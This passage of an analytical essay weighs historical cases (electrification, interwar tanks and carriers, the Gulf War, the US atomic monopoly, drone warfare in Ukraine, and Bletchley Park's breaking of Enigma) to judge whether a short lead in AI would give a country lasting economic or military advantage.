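A country could lead in invention, by building the first working machine of some kind; in making electrical equipment, by outselling its rivals; or in use, by running more of its industry on electricity. Between about 1880 and 1930 different countries held these leads, and some lasted far longer than others.

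### Who was ahead, and in what

No country kept a lead in invention for long. In the winter of 1866–67 Werner Siemens in Berlin and Charles Wheatstone in London independently built dynamos that powered their own magnets, and the Royal Society heard about both machines at the same meeting. In the spring of 1888 Galileo Ferraris in Turin and Nikola Tesla in New York published designs for an alternating-current motor within about two months of each other. The German company AEG had a practical version by 1889.

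Germany and the United States led in making electrical equipment for decades. By 1913 Germany exported more of it than any other country, while General Electric, Westinghouse and Siemens controlled several of the largest manufacturers in Britain. Japan began with foreign designs. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, quote the economist Ryoshin Minami, who judged Japan's factory electrification "entirely dependent on borrowed technology."

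It is harder to say which country led in use, because that depends on the measure. Motors supplied just over half of American factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright give no figures for the British and Japanese shares, but by their account Japan's changeover was more complete than America's by 1930, and Britain had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. By this measure, the American lead disappeared within one or two decades.

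Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, measured how much electricity manufacturers used per worker and found a lasting American lead. For much of the period before the Second World War, an American factory worker used three times as much electricity as a European one, and Japanese workers used even less. Britain, Germany, France and Japan had roughly reached the American level of 1907 by the early 1920s and the American level of 1920 by the mid-1930s, so they were about 15 years behind both times.

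Both measures can be right. A workshop in which ten weavers share one small motor runs entirely on electricity but uses very little of it. Japan had many such workshops, so it could finish replacing steam engines long before its workers had as much power as American workers did. Electricity per worker is probably the better guide to output, because a worker with more power can usually run more or larger machines.

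Ristuccia and Solomou attribute the American lead to cheap fuel. British manufacturers paid about 1.65 American cents per kilowatt-hour in 1935, while American manufacturers paid 1.27 cents in 1929 and 1.02 cents in 1937. American labour also cost at least twice as much, relative to electricity, as labour in the other four countries, so American employers had more reason to replace workers with powered machines. Copying American motors could not give British manufacturers coal and oil at American prices.

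### Early profits or wide adoption

Many political scientists have explained the rise of great powers by their leading sectors, the new and fast-growing industries of each age. In this theory, the first country whose firms dominate such an industry earns monopoly profits until its rivals catch up, and uses them to pull ahead. Daniel Drezner summarized the historical claim by saying that great powers became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors," as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. If he was right, even a fairly short lead in AI could be worth a lot, provided it lasted long enough to bring in the profits.

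Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist on whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the important gap between countries opens much later, because firms in many industries first have to adapt a general-purpose technology to their own work. That takes many ordinary engineers rather than a few outstanding scientists. A country that trains enough engineers gains in many industries at once and can overtake the country that invented the technology.

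Engineers' schooling has varied over time. Replying to reviewers in an *Asia Policy* roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Ding mentions the night lectures of British mechanics' institutes during the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the late 20th century. Both spread the practical knowledge that firms needed. Ding doesn't claim that the spread of such knowledge explains everything about a country's rise. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said his narrower question about Britain was how technology drove its rise, if it did.

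Ding uses synthetic dyes, the standard example of a leading sector, as evidence against the leading-sector theory. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies produced most of the world's supply. Germany also had the star scientists and the profits. Ding argues that the United States still got the larger economic advantage from chemistry, because American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries.

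The new profession of chemical engineering made this possible. Chemical engineers broke production down into standard steps, such as distilling, filtering and drying, that were used in many different plants. An engineer who had learned to distil petroleum could use much of that knowledge to make alcohol, whereas a chemist's discovery of a new blue dye was of little use outside the dye trade. David and Wright note that the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg treats chemical engineering as a general-purpose technology.

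But chemical engineering also came late. The consultant Arthur D. Little did not name these standard steps "unit operations" until 1915, and David and Wright place the growth of continuous chemical production in the same era as the factory surge of the 1920s. Chemical engineering therefore helps explain why Germany failed to pull ahead of the United States after the First World War more than it explains what happened before 1914.

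Comparisons between Germany and Britain give Ding stronger support. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* finds that output per manufacturing worker was broadly similar in the two countries throughout 1871–1938. Germany dominated dyes and led the world in exports of electrical equipment for part of that time, but the profits from these industries did not make its factories as a whole more productive than Britain's.

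### An American lead older than the electric motor

Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain because of machine tools and the "American system" of manufacturing, in which factories made products such as guns from interchangeable parts. He does not credit electricity, and the dates support him. The United States pulled decisively ahead of Britain in output per worker in the 1890s, when motors still supplied very little factory power and the surge of the 1920s was decades away. Electrification therefore cannot have created the American lead, though it may have widened it.

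Machine tools raise a separate problem because American factories were already far ahead. *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004) estimates American output per worker as a percentage of the British level.

| Year | Manufacturing | Services | Agriculture | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 239 | 85 | 78 | 94 |
| 1870 | 183 | 77 | 92 | 94 |
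| 1890 | 194 | 104 | 97 | 100 |
| 1910 | 202 | 119 | 109 | 125 |

American manufacturing workers produced more than twice as much as British ones in 1840, four decades before anyone sold electricity from a central station. That ratio was lower in 1910 than in 1840. Between 1870 and 1910 it rose by about 10%, while the ratio for services rose by 54%. The manufacturing ratio should have risen steeply if machine tools had spread through American factories in those years and been decisive in the competition with Britain.

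Americans could be so far ahead in factories and still behind overall because most of them worked on farms. In 1849 a worker produced about $168 a year in American agriculture, $410 in industry and $500 in services. The average across all American workers was only $286 because 60% of them worked in agriculture, compared with 28% in Britain. If American workers had been divided among the three sectors in British proportions, and each had produced the average for their sector, the national average would have been about $369, or 29% higher.

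By 1909 agriculture's share of American workers had fallen to 30%. This shift out of agriculture and the improvement in services account for most of why American productivity overtook Britain's. Services improved most in transport and utilities, where American productivity rose from 88% of the British level in 1870 to 191% in 1910. Railway companies had learned to handle large volumes at low margins, and steamship lines, city tramways, and telegraph and telephone companies adopted similar methods. Ding could fairly call this wide adoption, but the technologies that spread were mostly different from the machine tools his account relies on, and they spread mainly outside the factory.

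Broadberry (1998) finds in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* that both countries did so largely by moving people and capital out of agriculture and by doing relatively better in services. In Broadberry's *Manufacturing and the Convergence Hypothesis*, the productivity ratios between British, German and American manufacturers stay fairly stable over the long run, which would be surprising if each new technology had changed the three countries' ranking.

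Broadberry and Irwin trace the early American advantage in manufacturing to conditions that long predate electricity. The United States had plenty of land and raw materials but few skilled craftsmen, so its manufacturers relied heavily on machines and materials to make standardized goods. British manufacturers had many craftsmen and fewer natural resources, and they made more goods to order. Each approach suited its country, and both kept improving, which helps explain why the gap persisted. When electric motors arrived, American manufacturers were already used to paying for machines to save labour.

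These ratios are estimates, projected back from 1910 with separate series for output and employment. A rough independent check for 1850 puts the whole American economy at 96% of the British level, compared with 90% from the projection, but it doesn't test the manufacturing figure. Other economists date the overtaking earlier. *Changing Economic Leadership*, by Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, places it before the date implied by the widely used Maddison database. If the overtaking did happen earlier, electricity could explain even less of it.

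### What the followers gained

The one clear advantage of adopting electricity later was being able to skip the leader's mistakes. Britain's early electricity supply was more decentralised than America's, with many small companies and few regional networks. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903. They used group drive first, as American factories had, and began switching to unit drive in the 1920s.

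David and Wright argue that later adopters can move faster because they do not have to repeat "the steps and mis-steps" of the pioneer. Japan's steam age was short for this reason. Many small weaving businesses went straight from hand looms to electric ones because they could afford a small motor but had not been able to afford a steam engine. When two large competitors entered the match industry in the 1920s, small factories survived by buying German-designed machines and running them on small motors.

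Their productivity improved too, but not by the same amount. The table gives yearly TFP growth in manufacturing, as David and Wright report it.

| Country | Before the surge | During the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | Just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

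Over the three decades, Japan's growth averaged about 2.9% a year, slightly faster than the 2.5% in America, the leader. David and Wright infer from Japan's smoother path that the First World War may have delayed the rebuilding of American factories and left more to gain in the 1920s. The Japanese evidence is fragile, however, because an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures, which adjust for working hours and how intensively factories used their equipment, but the resemblance to the American surge depends on using them.

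Britain's surge was similar in kind to America's. Between 1924 and 1937, capital per unit of output fell in every industry group, much as it had in the United States. Growth was faster after 1929 than before, which fits the late arrival of the grid. But catching up in the use of electric motors did not close the productivity gap. British TFP growth stayed far below the American rate of the 1920s, and in that decade the United States increased its lead in output per worker over both Britain and Germany.

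British manufacturers had also lost export markets after the war and faced an overvalued pound, so electricity was only one of many differences between the two economies. David and Wright particularly emphasize schooling. Managers of electrified factories wanted workers who could read instructions, do arithmetic and learn one routine after another, and American high schools were producing large numbers of them. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no new system of technical schooling replaced them.

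This evidence supports Ding's general view that a technology needs widely held skills, but he stresses engineers, while David and Wright stress factory workers who were easy to train and managers with the right experience. A government that followed Ding's advice and expanded its engineering schools might still have had a shortage of skills on the factory floor.

Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that electrification had a predictable effect on productivity. The four followers increased their use of electricity in similar ways, but their productivity followed different paths. Productivity growth accelerated in Britain and Japan between the wars. In France it roughly doubled in the 1920s and then stalled in the 1930s. In Germany it rose from 2.1% a year before 1913 to 2.8% in 1925–38, a difference too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

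They also compared 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. Industries in which electricity use per worker grew faster tended to raise output per worker faster, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in electrification statistically accounted for about 5% of the variation in productivity growth. When they combined TFP with the contribution of capital, the correlation with growth in electricity use was 0.57. They call this correlation mild, though it is well above zero. Five years, including a slump and a recovery, is a short period in which to look for gains from rebuilding factories. Booming demand could also explain part of either correlation, as it could in the American data.

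In an earlier paper, Ristuccia and Solomou interpreted much the same record more favourably. They found that the acceleration in Britain, Japan and the United States was correlated with the spread of electricity, and that the United States accelerated first because electricity spread much faster there. The two papers agree that Germany is the exception. Wide adoption seems to have helped most countries that had the other things needed to benefit from it, but nobody could have predicted a country's gains just from how widely it used electric motors.

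### Governments and population

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner objects that Ding's book is "devoid of politics." He argues that Ding describes what happens to countries that spread a technology well or badly, but not the political choices that lead them to do so. Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei add that governments sometimes block a technology on purpose. They also ask for a way to recognise a good training system before it succeeds, since otherwise one can always say afterwards that the winner had one.

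Legislation affected how quickly manufacturers adopted electricity. In the United States, state regulation helped bring manufacturers cheap power, and immigration laws made their workers more expensive. British manufacturers got a national grid only after Parliament acted in 1926. If it had acted in 1906, Britain's lag might have been much shorter. Delays that seem inherent to a technology may therefore be partly due to legislative inaction.

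Ding replies that he has shown which institutions need explaining, but accepts that he has not fully explained them. He suggests that few people lobby for training engineers because the benefits are spread widely, and that countries with decentralised science and technology systems may respond better to new demands for skills. He does not extend the point about decentralisation to infrastructure, where Britain's many small electricity companies are an argument for central coordination.

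Drezner also doubts that the theory is much use in advance. Nobody can be certain which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and few politicians will invest today in an advantage thirty years away. Both points apply to the lag argument too. It depends on AI being a general-purpose technology like electricity, and historians could classify electricity that way only after it had spread.

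David Kang objects in his review that power depends on the size of an economy as well as its efficiency. With a far smaller population, Japan could hardly have matched the United States in the 1990s, however widely it had adopted computers. Ding answers that he measures power by combining total output with output per person, and that Japan came close enough on both to count as a serious challenger.

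Size matters at least as much in the older contest between the United States and Britain. Around 1880 the United States had about 50 million people and the United Kingdom about 35 million. Broadberry and Irwin put American income per person at 79% of the British level at the time. By those figures, the American economy was already roughly a tenth larger than the British one before the United States overtook Britain in productivity and before American factories used much electricity. Much of America's later weight in the world came from immigration, high birth rates and land.

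### Leads of months and leads of decades

Thomas Edison's company opened a public power station at Holborn Viaduct in London in January 1882, eight months before its better-known station at Pearl Street in Manhattan. Britain did not keep this lead. Within a generation it was far behind the United States in cheap industrial power, and Parliament did not approve a national grid until more than forty years after the Holborn station opened.

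Germany's lead in electrical equipment lasted much longer but did not raise its manufacturing productivity above Britain's. In the mid-1930s the United States was still about 15 years ahead in electricity per worker, although any manufacturer in Europe or Japan could by then buy the same kinds of motor. Leads in invention were short because countries copied one another, but differences in fuel, wages, schooling and regulation remained.

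The economic half of the third premise therefore needs a qualification. As the lag argument requires, being first to invent did not decide which country prospered. Wide adoption alone did not decide it either, since by 1930 Japan had replaced steam with electricity more completely than the United States and was still much poorer. A lead of a few months in AI models looks most like the leads in invention, so this record suggests it would fade. A lead in using AI could last for many years, even if every country had access to equally good models.

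Rivals could copy electrical technology so quickly partly because its owners wanted to sell it, since a power station was worth little without customers. Edison's company itself built the London station, American and German manufacturers opened factories abroad, and Henry Ford publicised his production methods. An owner that could benefit from a technology without selling it, such as an army or an intelligence service, would have far less reason to let rivals see how it worked.

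## How long armed forces take to turn new technology into power

An army that keeps a new weapon secret still has to learn how to use it. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916 and commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But Germany made the best use of tanks in 1940, and by the end of 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces than Britain. Both cases fit the military part of the lag argument's third premise, that military power comes from adopting a technology widely and well rather than inventing it first. The atomic bomb does not fit, because it had its effect within weeks of the first test.

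### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) explains such differences with his adoption-capacity theory. Under this theory, a military innovation requires both money and changes in how a force recruits, trains and operates. A state must be able to provide both, and how much of each the innovation requires determines how far and how fast it spreads.

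Organisations that did well with the old methods often find it hardest to change. Horowitz applies this even to terrorist groups. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, although it was cheap, while al-Qaeda did. Navies had a similar experience after 1906, when Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* and made every older battleship obsolete, including its own. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, so it gained on Britain after a period of inferiority. The table shows how three of the cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* fit the theory.

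| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies; most others chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | Major powers first, then some poorer states |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly newer groups |

Rich countries can quickly pull ahead with an innovation that costs a lot but requires little reorganisation. If a force must reorganise to use it, the inventor may lose its lead to a more flexible rival. It is hard to know in advance which forces are flexible. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, critics object that Horowitz judges a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and they propose size as a better measure. Since scholars disagree about how to measure flexibility even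 in past cases, they can hardly be confident about which army will adapt best to AI.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that once equipment has arrived, its effect depends mainly on force employment, meaning how troops use their weapons in battle. Skilled troops spread out, hide, and coordinate their infantry, tanks and artillery. These skills have become more important since 1900, he argues, because soldiers need them to survive increasingly deadly weapons. A 2005 review of the book states the claim a little more modestly, giving force employment as big a role as numbers or technology.

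### Tanks from 1916 to 1940

The first tank attack, on the Somme on 15 September 1916, used fewer than fifty tanks. They moved at walking pace, and many broke down. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British attacked with nearly 400 fighting tanks and advanced up to five miles in a day, but the Germans retook much of the ground within three weeks. By the Battle of Amiens in August 1918, British commanders had learned to combine tanks with infantry, aircraft and accurate artillery. More than 400 tanks fought on the first day, but only a handful were still running on the fifth.

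Two years of war had therefore taught the British much of the tactics they needed, but their machines were still too slow and unreliable to exploit a breakthrough. As with electric motors, the long delay that followed was partly due to the time engineers needed to finish the technology.

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks. German officers studied them anyway, held exercises with dummy vehicles, and trained at a secret school in the Soviet Union from 1929 to 1933. In October 1935 the German army formed its first three panzer divisions. These combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, and their commanders gave orders by radio. Britain had tested a similar mixed force in 1927 but soon disbanded it.

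When Germany attacked in May 1940, France had roughly 3,000 tanks and Germany had about 2,400, more than half of them light models. The best French tanks had thicker armour and more powerful guns. On 16 May, in the village of Stonne, one French Char B1 drove along a German column, knocked out 13 tanks and survived about 140 hits.

But the French army had assigned many of its tanks to battalions that supported the infantry, and it had formed its first divisions of heavy tanks only in January 1940. On 14 May, the day after German troops crossed the river Meuse near Sedan, a French corps commander had one of these divisions close enough to counterattack, but he split it into small groups spread along about 20 km of front, where they could do little. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

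The French tanks also had weaknesses. Many had no radio, and in most, one man had to command the tank while loading, aiming and firing the turret gun. French generals had also sent their best mobile troops north into Belgium and the Netherlands, away from the main German attack, and the Germans had stronger air support. France's defeat is therefore good evidence that armour and guns were not enough, but it does not show how much of the German victory came from better organisation.

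Germany defeated France 24 years after the first tank attack, but less than five years after forming its first panzer divisions. Once the German army had workable machines and commanders who wanted to use them in a new way, it reorganised about as fast as the American firms that bought computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Carriers between the wars

Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers for largely political reasons. In April 1918, five months before the carrier *Argus* joined the fleet, the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force. The navy did not regain full control of its aircraft until 1939. Few naval officers made a career in aviation in those years, and the air force gave priority to its own bombers and fighters. The navy entered the Second World War with biplanes as its main torpedo bombers.

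The United States commissioned its first carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, in 1922. In war games at the Naval War College, carriers had done best when they launched many aircraft at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925, tested this at sea. He parked aircraft on the flight deck and drilled the crews to move them quickly, which raised the number the *Langley* could operate from about a dozen to about forty. From 1926 the law required carrier captains to be trained in aviation, so a naval officer could fly without giving up the chance of senior command. In an exercise in January 1929, aircraft from the *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal.

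Japan commissioned its first carrier in 1922, with help from British advisers. In April 1941 it grouped its large carriers into a single striking force, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The attack came 23 years after the *Argus* entered service. For much of that time no one had built carrier aircraft that could carry heavy bombs a long way, so again the delay was only partly organisational.

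Japan's lead in using carriers together gave it about six months of victories. In June 1942, at Midway, it lost four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. The United States was already building more than a dozen large carriers, and by late 1943 its admirals were also using them in groups. Japan had a real lead, but it could not win the war before the United States, which had a larger economy, copied its method and outbuilt it.

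### What won the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main example, the 1991 Gulf War, points the other way. In *Situational Awareness*, he notes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. He credits the Coalition's easy victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked in the dark and in dust storms.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argues that this explanation leaves out half of what happened. The Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war, which was also very one-sided. Better equipment alone cannot explain this, because the US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without the new sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, the resident team plays an enemy with Soviet T-72 tanks and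 nearly always beats visiting units with the modern American M1A1.

Superior skill alone cannot explain the Coalition's low losses either. Israel's troops in 1967 were probably about as superior to their opponents as the Coalition's were to the Iraqis, yet they suffered far heavier losses. Biddle argues that the new technology let skilled troops punish their opponents' mistakes much more severely than before.

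The Iraqis made many mistakes. The Republican Guard, their best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and on the flat desert gunners could see the piles from thousands of metres away and aim at them. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. On 26 February 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops attacked a Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles, including those hit during later counterattacks, and lost one to Iraqi fire.

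Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army rebuilt this battle in a computer simulation and reran it under different conditions. The attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
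| No thermal sights, and Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | More than 25 |

Correcting the two Iraqi mistakes increased American vehicle losses more than taking away the Americans' thermal sights and air supremacy did. A tank in a proper pit stays below ground until its crew can see a target, so even an attacker whose thermal sights work through a sandstorm has nothing to shoot at before then. Air supremacy helped because Iraqi crews had left their tanks to shelter from bombing, but with a warning they would have had time to get back in. Either mistake alone was enough to lose the battle, so an army facing advanced technology has to do nearly everything right.

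However, the simulation overstates the Iraqis' skill. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a reply to his critics, that the simulated Iraqis have American-level skill in everything except the mistakes that the researchers add. The run in which the Americans lose almost 50 vehicles therefore pits them against something like an American unit in Iraqi tanks. The real Iraqi army could not have reached that level of skill just by digging deeper fighting positions.

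The reply also describes rival explanations from Daryl Press, who thinks that either the technology or the skill would have been enough for a one-sided victory, and Thomas Keaney, who stresses air power. Biddle answers Press that everyone had expected the Coalition to win, and the surprise was how few soldiers it lost. That is a fair answer for a historian of the war, but Press's question is closer to Aschenbrenner's, because a country seeking dominance could accept ten times the Coalition's losses and still get what it wanted.

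Other critics, cited by Rochlin and Demchak, doubt that the Gulf War can serve as a yardstick at all, warning that after the opening days of the air campaign the fighting resembled an organised exercise. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the air campaigns over Bosnia and Kosovo convinced many Americans that air power could achieve most of their goals, even though local ground forces also fought in both wars.

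Biddle concludes more broadly that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. If he is right, a lead in military AI would help most against an unskilled opponent. Nobody knows how skilled China's armed forces are, because they have not fought a large war since 1979.

The Coalition's advantage had also taken a long time to build. *The Army of Desert Storm*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes the force sent to Saudi Arabia as the product of almost twenty years of reform.

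| System | Start of programme | First delivery to troops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 tank | 1972 | 1980 | 8 |
| Apache attack helicopter | 1972 | 1983 | 11 |
| Patriot air defence missile | 1965 | 1984 | 19 |

While engineers developed these weapons, General William DePuy and his successors rewrote the Army's main field manual in 1976 and again in 1982. Planners redesigned its divisions around the new equipment, and career officers came to spend about one year in four at some kind of school. *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center, 1976-1984* (Chapman 1992) covers the creation of the desert training ground in the same period. A country that stole the plans of the M1 in 1980 would have acquired almost none of this doctrine, organization or training.

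The Coalition in Aschenbrenner's comparison had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it had also spent nearly two decades learning to use them. Superintelligent systems might invent new weapons in months, but the leading country would still have to build them and reorganise its forces around them.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The atomic bomb needed much less reorganisation. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and three weeks later destroyed Hiroshima with another. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, though historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed to that decision and how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war did. American airmen dropped the bombs from modified versions of a bomber they already flew, and their special unit was only eight months old. Horowitz therefore classes nuclear weapons as expensive but easy to adopt organisationally.

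The people who built and dropped the atomic bomb, like the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, affected the war without waiting for the rest of the armed forces, let alone the economy, to adapt. This is the strongest case against the third premise.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. That four-year lead was about seven times the average gap between American and Chinese AI models. During those years, the Soviet government still tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain in response, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

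American leaders had far fewer atomic bombs than most people assumed. According to figures the US government later declassified, the stockpile contained 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The main early type weighed about five tons and took about forty people two days to assemble. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty aircraft that could drop one, all based in New Mexico. To reach most Soviet cities, they would first have had to fly to bases overseas.

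In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

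The American nuclear monopoly may have had effects that are hard to see, such as deterring a Soviet invasion. President Truman was also unwilling to start a war merely to stop a second country from getting nuclear weapons, and a more ruthless leader might have threatened one. But with the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947, even a ruthless leader could not have conquered the Soviet Union, which had survived the loss of more than twenty million people in the war against Germany.

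The American nuclear monopoly shows that an advantage gained without wide adoption can fall well short of domination until factories have produced enough weapons and enough aircraft to deliver them. Software would avoid the limit on producing weapons, because anyone with the computing power can run another copy. A country with an AI lead today would also have to deal with its rival's nuclear weapons, which the United States did not have to do before 1949.

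### Ukraine and the Pentagon

AI has spread fastest in war on small, cheap drones. In Ukraine, pilots on both sides steer explosive drones into their targets through a video link. After defenders learned to jam the radio signal, Russian units began in 2024 to use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Ukraine was fielding large numbers of its own by 2025. Engineers on both sides also added image-recognition software that keeps a drone on target over the last few hundred metres after the pilot loses contact. A new radio frequency or piece of software may work for only weeks or months before the enemy counters it.

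Ukraine also changed how it organised its armed forces during the war. In 2024 it created a separate branch for drones. In 2025 it let units earn points for hits they could prove on video and spend the points on equipment in an online marketplace. Soldiers at the front could then choose what to order without waiting for a ministry to write the specifications.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of AI, claims in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) that military superiority now lies in the "velocity of adaptation". It predicts that a force able to change its tactics overnight will crush one stuck in a procurement cycle of several years. The war in Ukraine supports only part of this. Fast learners have done better than slow ones, but both armies learned fast, and by the end of 2025 neither had crushed the other. SCSP itself thinks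 that a battlefield where little can hide favours the defender.

The United States has tried to buy AI and drones faster in peacetime, with mixed results. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds. That was much quicker than the eight years it took to field the M1. Buying access to AI models is even quicker. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened a website where its roughly three million staff could use Google's Gemini.

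Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that deployment is not diffusion also applies to armed forces. An officer can use a chatbot to shorten a memo without changing how the army fights. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, treats the larger change as work still to do. It warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability" and discusses AI's effect on mission command, in which commanders set a goal and leave the method to subordinates.

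Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, expects human judgement to keep limiting what armed forces can do with AI. He argues that AI helps them gather information and strike, but people still have to judge what a situation means and what is worth fighting for. He thinks that as machines do more of the other work, armed forces will depend more on that judgement and their organisations will become more complicated. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which is far more confident than his arguments justify. His point about organisation does not depend on that forecast, since armed forces have to reorganise around much weaker systems too.

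A paper from OpenAI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, suggests that general models may change international security more than specialised ones, such as those that guide a weapon to its target. If so, the most important uses of AI may also be the slowest to arrive. Target-recognition software can be added to a drone that soldiers already fly. A model that plans operations or manages supplies would change the work of whole headquarters, and commanders would need to test it before trusting it with lives.

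In Horowitz's terms, running a capable model is fairly cheap, because anyone can download open-weight models that trail the best ones by a few months, but adopting one requires large organisational changes. His theory then implies that the advantage would go to the most adaptable armed forces rather than the country with the best laboratory. This could change if AI systems supplied the skills that soldiers now have to learn. The US Army took years to train good tank crews, but it could copy a program that fought as well as a good crew onto every vehicle in a day. No army has yet shown that software can replace trained soldiers across a whole battle.

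Armed forces learn to use new technology faster in war. The British army went from its first tank attack to the Battle of Amiens in two years, and the US Navy learned to fight with groups of carriers in about the same time. But their enemies also learn faster, so leads are shorter too. A side that is ahead by a few months gains most if the fighting ends before its opponent can adapt. By June 1940 the French army had learned to hold villages and woods as strongpoints behind the front, and it inflicted heavy losses on the Germans on the Somme, but it had already lost most of its best divisions.

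A seven-month lead in AI is longer than the six-week campaign in France in 1940, so it could in principle decide a war. But the leading country would have to turn its better models into a working force before its rival had equally good models. The US Army had M1 tanks for eleven years before using them in battle against Iraq.

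## Bletchley Park as a narrow lead that paid off quickly

In June 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, began reading radio messages from German submarines, or U-boats, almost as soon as the crews sent them. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, could then steer merchant convoys away from the U-boats without new ships. Bletchley is the best historical case of a narrow channel because a few thousand people gave a whole alliance a large advantage while the economy and most of the armed forces worked as before.

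### How one guessed phrase opened a day's messages

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and a row of wired wheels, or rotors. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. Sender and receiver had to set up their machines identically, following a secret list of daily settings. Anyone who captured an Enigma still needed the day's settings, or key, to read the messages.

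Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma around the end of 1932. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they gave British and French codebreakers their methods and copies of the machine. The Polish methods relied on a weakness in how operators announced each message's settings, and Germany largely removed that weakness in May 1940. By then the mathematician Alan Turing had designed the bombe, a machine that could find the key from a guess at part of a message. The first one went into operation in March 1940.

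Codebreakers called such a guess a crib. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, cites reports that always began with the German for "from weather station Boulogne". Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so codebreakers could slide the phrase along the enciphered text and rule out every position where a letter lined up with itself. The bombe then searched for rotor settings that could have produced the enciphered text from the phrase. Operators usually chose three rotors from a box of five, which gave 60 possible orders. Each order had 17,576 starting positions, for a total of about a million combinations.

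Operators also plugged in cables that swapped pairs of letters, which raised the number of possible settings to about 159 million million million. The bombe could rule out many of these at once. At each rotor position it started from one possible swap, such as A with B, and its wiring traced the other swaps the crib would require. If these included A with C, the first swap was impossible. When every partner for A led to a contradiction, the rotor position was wrong and the machine moved on. It stopped only at the few positions that passed, and staff checked those by hand.

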